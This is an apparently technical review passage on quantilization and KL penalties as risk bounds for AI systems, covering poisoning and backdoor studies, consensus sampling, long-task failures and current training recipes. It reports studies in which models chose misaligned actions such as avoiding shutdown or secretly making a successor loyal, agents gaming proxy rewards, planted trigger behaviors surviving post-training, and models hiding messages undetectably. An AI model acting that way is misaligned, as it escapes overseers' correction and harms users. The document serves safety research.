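| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The percentages are the win rates of the agent named first. When the team doubled the episode length without raising the budget, the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often.

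A policy that always behaves in a way the base does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats from the base. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, but this is a guess, not a measurement. If they are right, the agents were further from human teachers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. The study is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little. The behavior was simple and earned a high reward, but its simplicity didn't come from being optimal, as it does for the maximizing policy in the theorem. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior while diverging little from it, but not the whole theorem.

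A quantilizer would need a very small q to do the same. If Mixtral stays silent in one of every 22,000 conversations, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one of every 220.

### Harmful behavior in pretrained models

A language model's base distribution usually comes from pretraining on web text, written by many people whom nobody has chosen to trust. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much this text affects a model's behavior by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. Each model chose between two actions for an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios. One action was aligned with the developers' intentions, and the other was a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or secretly making a successor loyal to the assistant. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks, and the team wrote synthetic training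 documents about only the article scenarios.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% is weak evidence of a harmful inclination. The rates also don't measure how often a model would come up with such an action unprompted. But they give little reason to trust the base distribution. If an action has a base probability of 45%, any quantilizer with q below 0.45 may take it every time, and a 0.09-quantilizer may do the same with an action whose base probability is only 9%.

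Further training only partly helps. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added stories of aligned AI. A developer can therefore improve the base considerably by changing its training data, but 9% is still far above the one-in-a-billion rates that make a ratio cap useful.

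An attacker can also put harmful behavior into the base by planting documents in the web text that developers collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a behavior in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That behavior was only writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and further clean training gradually weakened a related behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful planted behavior can survive clean post-training, strengthens with model size and doesn't show in capability tests on clean inputs.

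With a trigger of this kind, the bound still holds but offers little protection. Suppose the poisoned base takes a harmful action 99.9% of the time when the trigger is present and almost never otherwise. Its average cost over ordinary inputs is very low, but when the trigger appears, even a proxy that ranks the harmful action last hardly helps. The top 1% of the base then consists of the 0.1% that is harmless and 0.9% that is harmful, so a 0.01-quantilizer takes the harmful action 90% of the time.

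### An imitator that asks for help

An ordinary imitator gives too much probability to things people would never do. One remedy is an imitator that deliberately gives too little. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). At each step, it weights and ranks its models of the demonstrator by how well they fit the evidence. It keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. When these models disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

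In the office's first power cut, one model of the manager would replace the lamps, and the variant would shut off the ventilation. If the imitator considers both models plausible, the lowest probability either model gives each action is zero, so it asks the manager. If it considers only the careful model plausible, it replaces the lamps. The variant doesn't make a shutoff more likely in either case.

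If the imitator initially gives weight w to the true model of the demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − α/w, that model is always among those the imitator keeps under consideration. While the true model is among them, the imitator never chooses an action itself with higher probability than the demonstrator would. This gives the missing constant c = 1, so a q-quantilizer built on the imitator has a cap of 1/q relative to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL divergence, that any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the trusted policy.

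A quantilizer could also ask less often than the imitator. It may raise each minimum by a factor of 1/q, so it has to ask only when the minimums add up to less than q. But the system learns about the demonstrator by asking, so asking less would slow its learning.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching the mixture they like. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

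The general bounds are far weaker than this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum, over all time, of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But if all the restaurant models start equally likely, the limit on that sum is about 2 × 10^50. Their bound on bad events is also weak. In this example, it limits only the probability of events that have a probability below e^(−10^16) under the demonstrator. For a single decision, a simple argument shows that a bad action is at most twice as likely as it is under the demonstrator. The imitator takes the action with at most the demonstrator's probability, and if it asks instead, the demonstrator takes the action with that same probability.

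The method assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models considered, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general guidance on estimating it. The exact method is also intractable, and no leading language model works this way. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of possible demonstrators, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

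### Sampling where several models agree

Kalai and colleagues also use several models, but don't require any of them to match a demonstrator exactly. Their *consensus sampling* takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It then works in rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
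3. Accept the output with probability (average of the s smallest) / (average of all k). Otherwise start another round.

If no round out of R accepts an output, the system abstains.

For example, let k = 3 and s = 2. If the models assign probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 to an ordinary output, the system accepts it 90% of the time. If an unsafe model instead assigns a probability of 0.3 to a harmful output and the other two assign it one in a billion, the average of all three is about 0.1, so the system accepts the output one time in 100 million.

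In any round, the average over all k models cancels, so the chance of returning a given output is the average of its s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed its average probability under the safe models, whichever they are. Over at most R rounds, an output's probability is therefore at most R times its average under the safe models, and the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If designers use consensus sampling as the base for a q-quantilizer and count abstaining as one of its actions, the combined cap is R/q. With R = 10 and q = 0.01, a one-in-a-million risk could rise to one in a thousand.

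Like the quantilizer's guarantee, this bound covers harms that nobody can recognize. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program, in ways that provably no practical inspection can detect. But the model that hid the message gives that image a much higher probability than other models do, and consensus sampling uses this difference.

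One experiment tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly. With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

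Different models agree much less. The *overlap* of the safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability any of them gives that output. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, each round accepts with probability at least 0.1. With 10 rounds, the system then abstains at most 35% of the time. Guaranteeing that it abstains less than 1% of the time takes 44 rounds, which raises the cap to 44.

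For long texts, the overlap can be tiny. Suppose two safe models differ only in punctuation. At each of 1,000 places, one uses a dash 60% of the time and the other 40%, independently of earlier choices. Their overlap is below two in a billion. If the third model gives zero probability to everything they write, the system needs more than a billion rounds to answer half the time, and a cap of a billion rounds would allow the one-in-a-billion catastrophe to become certain. Real models may do better, since a good one tends to continue the style a text already has. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. They suggest using the technique for short or constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions, or training models to stay close to a common small model.

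The method also requires that models don't fail together. An attacker has to plant the same behavior in more than k − s of the models to get it past the method. But developers who collect text from the same websites may collect the same poisoned documents, so models from three different companies won't necessarily fail independently.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to remove the abstentions. Its *reliable consensus sampling* keeps the outputs rejected in the R rounds. If every round fails, it considers the outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose n − s largest model probabilities have the highest sum, where n is the number of models. The paper claims the same kind of risk bound plus a negligible term. But this term is the probability that ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained, multiplied by the risk that the fallback returns an unsafe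 output. It is negligible only if abstention was already rare, and in the paper's experiments ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72% to 83% of the time.

The paper reports a "safe rate" about six times as high as that of the original method. That measure is the share of requests that end with a response from a safe model, so it counts an abstention as a failure. The shares of responses from unsafe models look different:

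| Setting | Original: abstains | Original: unsafe, all requests | Original: unsafe, answers only | Reliable version: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 72% | 8% | 28% | 17% |
| Half unsafe | 73% | 12% | 42% | 19% |
| Unsafe models collude | 83% | 16% | 91% | 32% |

The reliable version's answers are less likely to come from an unsafe model than the original method's. But it always answers, so on average it returns about twice as many unsafe-model responses per request. Whether it is an improvement depends on what happens when the original method abstains. If a person can take over, as when the pessimistic imitator asks for help, the original method is safer but requires that person for most requests.

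## Does the bound survive long tasks and approximate implementation?

Even with a trusted base distribution, the 1/q bound applies to only one draw. An agent that trades shares or writes software makes thousands of choices in a row. Its designers can quantilize each choice separately, which is easy to build, or quantilize the task as a whole, which keeps the bound.

### Caps multiply from step to step

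Taylor showed the difference with two independent games. In each game the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that much proxy utility, and the base distribution picks numbers uniformly. With q = 0.125, a system that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. A system that quantilizes the pair draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that sum to at least 1.5.

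Suppose hidden cost arises only when both numbers exceed 0.875. The base produces such a pair one time in 64 and the step-by-step system produces one every time, so its expected hidden cost is 64 times the base's. For the system that quantilizes the pair, the factor is 8, which is 1/q.

The step-by-step system earns more proxy utility, 1.875 compared with 1.667, but only because it optimizes harder. Quantilizing the pair with q = 1/64 would give the same factor of 64 and slightly more proxy utility, 1.882.

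Quantilizing each of T steps separately can multiply the base's expected cost by up to (1/q)^T, which is ten billion for ten steps at q = 0.1. Suppose a catastrophe with a hidden cost of 1,000,000 happens only when ten particular actions are taken in a row, and the base takes each of them 12.6% of the time. The base then causes the catastrophe about once in a billion tries, for an expected hidden cost of 0.001. If each of these actions ranks first at its step, a system that 0.1-quantilizes every step takes all ten every time, so its expected hidden cost is 1,000,000. None of the ten actions would look strange in a log, because a person takes each of them about one time in eight.

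Designers could instead choose a q for each step so that the per-step caps multiply to the cap they want for the whole task. The table shows the gains for a whole-task cap of 100, assuming that each step adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the proxy score. Gains are in standard deviations of the total score.

| Steps | q at each step | Gain, step by step | Gain, whole task at once |
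|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 1.89 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.99 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.43 | 2.67 |

On long tasks, a step-by-step system with a safe overall cap is therefore hardly better than imitation.

KL divergence also adds up over a long task. A language model that averages 0.001 nats per token reaches 20.7 nats after about 20,700 tokens, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion behavior certain. This is why the limit in the Mixtral experiment covered the whole conversation.

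### When costs add up across steps

Step-by-step quantilization keeps the bound if the games don't affect one another and the hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each game. The cap then limits each game's expected cost to 1/q times the base's, so the expected total is also at most 1/q times the base's total.

Taylor warned against relying on the assumption that costs are additive, using the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution flips a fair coin for each trade. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If that program is a dangerous AI, the harm is enormous. The base distribution has a probability of only about one in 10^301,030 of producing it. Yet no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so someone who assumed additive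 costs would conclude that the trader was at most twice as costly as flipping coins.

Taylor did not expect independent quantilization to produce this outcome, since ranking each trade by its own profit does not favor trades that spell something. But more ordinary harms can also depend on the whole sequence. For example, if a fund has to keep some of its shares and the proxy slightly favors selling, a 0.5-quantilizer sells every minute until none are left, whereas the base's purchases and sales roughly cancel.

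Taylor asked whether a weaker assumption would be enough. One possibility is to assume that the games are independent and that the hidden cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k choices. By the same arithmetic, the expected cost is then at most (1/q)^k times the base distribution's. If q = 0.1 and harms arise from pairs of choices, the expected cost is at most 100 times the base's, however long the task is.

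In most real tasks, though, early choices determine which situations arise later. Assigning the whole cost of the ten-action catastrophe to its last step makes the cost formally additive, but capping the final choice still gives little protection, because the step-by-step system reaches that step about 126 million times as often as the base distribution does.

### Quantilizing whole policies

Carey handles multi-step tasks by treating an entire policy as one action. One way to do this is to fix in advance the random choice the base would make in every possible situation. Each complete set of choices is a deterministic policy. The quantilizer ranks these policies by expected proxy utility, draws one from the top fraction q, and follows it to the end. Every possible sequence of events is then at most 1/q times as likely as under the base, so the bound covers harms that depend on the whole sequence.

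The distribution over policies still has to be sensible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents in environments where some states report a false reward. The paper points out that if there are many ways to reach and leave one such state, a wide range of high-scoring policies may all get their reward from it. Choosing at random among them then makes the agent no safer. The paper's remedy is to choose among policies that collect reward from different states, but the general version has to evaluate every fixed policy in the environment, and the paper describes it as for theoretical purposes only.

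Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, and an earlier post, worked out a more tractable version for *finite Markov decision processes*. These are models with a limited number of states, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty attached to states, with later steps counting for less. The designers know only that the base policy's average penalty is at most some number η. In the worst case, all of the penalty falls on the state whose share of the policy's time has grown most relative to its share of the base's time. A policy's guaranteed value is therefore

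average reward − η · (highest ratio of time spent in any state).

A policy that maximizes this is *quantilal*. The formula is Taylor's worst-case bound, with time spent in states replacing the probabilities of actions. It also fixes the problem with step-by-step quantilization, because a policy whose highest ratio is 100 can complete the ten-action catastrophe at most 100 times as often as the base.

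A quantilal policy is fairly simple, though it is not a draw from the top fraction of anything. It needs only the current state to select an action, and with standard discounting it can use the same rule at every step. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to randomize. Kosoy proved that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy in time polynomial in the model's size, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than optimizing.

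The guarantee covers a harm only if the state records it. To cover the stock trader's program, the state would have to include the full history of trades, and a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible histories. With that many states, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is still impractical. Designers also have to know the probabilities of moving between states, and Kosoy left learning them to future work.

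### Drawing enough samples

Developers can build a quantilizer from a language model without new training, as a comment on the forum post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* describes. The system draws samples from a model its developers trust, scores them to estimate the cutoff for the top fraction, and then redraws until a sample passes. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the same stopping rule to limit harmful responses, and gives the average number of draws as 1 divided by the chance that a draw passes. A 0.01-quantilizer thus takes about 100 draws per decision, plus the draws used to estimate the cutoff.

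An error in the cutoff changes the cap. If the system takes the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores as the cutoff for the top 1%, the true fraction above it is typically off by about a third, and the cap could easily be 75 or 150 instead of 100. The system can avoid this by drawing 1,000 fresh samples for each decision and picking one of the best ten at random. An action appears among the draws 1,000 · π₀(a) times on average, and the system picks each appearance with probability at most 1/10, so the cap is exactly 100.

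Errors in the scores don't loosen the cap, but they reduce the benefit. If the intended scores are normally distributed and the scorer adds independent noise with the same standard deviation, the 0.01-quantilizer's gain in the intended score falls from 2.67 standard deviations to 1.88.

When a quantilizer selects over a long task as a whole, each draw is a complete attempt. Selecting step by step takes far less computation. Ten steps at q = 0.1 take about 100 draws in total, while selecting equally hard among complete attempts could take ten billion. This efficiency is also dangerous, because it lets a developer apply an enormous amount of optimization without noticing. Complete attempts also have to run in a simulation or some other setting where they do no harm. If the system makes 100 attempts in the real world and keeps the best, it has already incurred the hidden cost of all 100.

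### Training a network to copy the top fraction

A developer could avoid drawing 100 samples each time by collecting samples from the top 1% once and training a network to produce more like them. The cap doesn't carry over to the network, because training barely penalizes an imitator for giving slightly too much probability to an action that never appears in its data.

In long tasks, even a perfectly trained network can exceed the cap. Suppose the base policy for an automated trader makes a risky bet in 1% of runs. Half of these bets win, which puts the run in the top group. After a loss, the base policy borrows money to double the bet 1% of the time. Assume for simplicity that this always works, and that a losing run can't reach the top group any other way. The top group is then 0.505% of all runs, so the cap should be about 198. A network that exactly copied the trader's behavior in each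 situation in these runs would always bet, and would always borrow after a loss. It would borrow in half of its runs, compared with one in 20,000 for the base policy, a ratio of 10,000. The ratio is so high because the network loses half of its first bets, while only about 1% of the runs it learned from include a loss.

Errors in a learned base can also make a system too rigid. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts in simulated robot tasks. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the networks put almost all their probability on a narrow range of actions, even when those actions were poor. Part of the KL penalty depends on the difference between the new policy's average action and the network's, and this part grows with the inverse square of the network's standard deviation.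 If the averages differ by 0.1, it is 0.5 nats at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 5,000 nats at 0.001. Training became slow and unstable, but improved when they used a base model whose uncertainty grew away from the data.

A quantilizer is straightforward to build by sampling, but not by training. In a comment on an article in Forethought's newsletter, one of the article's writers says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* says that a language-model quantilizer shouldn't be hard to make now, but expects it to perform too poorly in practice. These views are compatible because the easy version uses sampling, which repeats the search for every decision.

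### Experiments with small quantilizers

In *When to Use Quantilization*, a 2019 forum post, Carey wrote that finding out whether quantilization can help with realistic tasks would mainly require experiments. Carey's conference paper that year tested it on three games. For each game, Carey ranked human demonstrations by proxy reward, trained networks to copy the top fraction, and compared them with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with an ordinary reinforcement learner.

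| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the ordinary learner did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

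The quantilizers had a higher true reward than the ordinary learner in all three games. Only one quantilizer setting in one game clearly beat the imitation baseline, although the abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines. The paper is also inconsistent about which settings were tested. The methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.

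At q = 0.01, the networks had few demonstrations to learn from, with about 38 in the top fraction for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell. An exact quantilizer's expected proxy reward can't fall as q shrinks, so these networks probably didn't reproduce the top fraction well, and the game was a poor test of the theory.

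The Hopper success has a different problem, which is that the system had no cap on the ratio of its action probabilities to the base. The human players could push each joint only fully forward, fully back or not at all. The network predicted probabilities for these three options and then applied the average push. No player could have made a push of, say, 0.4, so its ratio to the base is infinite. The result does show that copying a few good demonstrations can work well.

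Everitt and colleagues tested a variant that uses no human demonstrations. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold, and stays there. Its protection depends on the assumption that only a small fraction f of states give false rewards. If there are also enough high-reward states, the agent's average loss compared with an agent that knows the true rewards is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². With 0.1% of states corrupt, that is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ordinary learner's loss can be close to 1. They also speculate that in CoastRunners, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose from a large range of winning policies.

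The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated value.

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
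|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer's advantage is large, but the column for one goal is puzzling. All three thresholds admit only the goal and the false tile, because empty tiles are worth only 0.1. Picking evenly between the two would average 0.45 at every threshold. A result of 0.05 means that the agent almost always ended up on the false tile, so the program can't have followed the definition in that case. With two and four goals, picking evenly would average 0.60 and 0.72, which is close to most of the results.

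### What current training does with the KL penalty

Some recent recipes for training language models keep the penalty, some change what it is measured against, and many leave it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the penalty as a typical part of RLHF. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, penalizes divergence from a frozen starting model with a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization.

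Recipes for reasoning and tool use often omit the penalty, in line with Lambert's account of agent training. *DeepTool* (2026) includes it in the objective but sets its coefficient to zero. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with a penalty on the whole course of a task, which is the version a bound on long tasks would need. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also lists a coefficient of zero.

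The reasons have little to do with safety. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the developers' two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for a second model. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that once training had begun to over-optimize, KL penalties stabilized it only by holding the policy so close to the reference that it stopped improving. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an ordinary penalty limits a policy's accuracy when the reference makes mistakes. Its method separates the total probability of correct answers from their relative probabilities. If training raised the total to 1 and left the relative probabilities unchanged, the result would be the base conditioned on answering correctly. Its cap would be 1 divided by the base's success rate,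 which is 5 for a problem the base solves one time in five and a million for a problem it solves one time in a million.

Other recipes keep a KL term but measure it from a recent version of the policy itself. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the version that generated the training data. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an "EMA anchor", a moving average of the policy's past versions. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's errors increased during training on tasks with rare rewards when the experimenters removed such a term, so it helps with stability. But it doesn't keep the policy near a trusted base, because the changes allowed at each update multiply, as they do in step-by-step quantilization. If each new version may double an action's probability, thirty versions can raise it by a factor of about a billion.

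When developers do keep a penalty on distance from a fixed base, common shortcuts weaken it for the actions that matter most to a ratio cap. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that K3, a popular way to estimate KL divergence from samples, gives biased gradients. When K3 is part of the training loss, as in the formula in *DeepTool*, it penalizes an action with a weight of 1 − 1/ratio, where the ratio is the action's current probability divided by its probability under the base. The weight is 0.99 for an action that has become 100 times as likely and still below 1 for one that has become a million times as likely. With the true KL divergence, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio, which is 4.6 for the first action and 13.8 for the second.

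Some developers also clip large log-ratios to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves that clipping changes the objective and that more samples don't correct this. With a limit of 5, for example, a millionfold increase in probability counts the same as a 150-fold one. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) adds that errors in the program that checks answers alter the target policy before training begins, and that weights on individual tokens reproduce a target for the whole text only under a strict condition.

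Most of these recipes come from research papers and modest training runs, so they don't show what the largest laboratories do privately. But a recipe with no reference policy can't provide a bound relative to a base distribution, and a penalty on trained weights doesn't provide one either. The nearest published guarantee of this kind appears to be consensus sampling, which bounds risk relative to the safest of several given models. Kalai and colleagues present it as a sampling algorithm and make no claim about the safety of any laboratory's deployed model.
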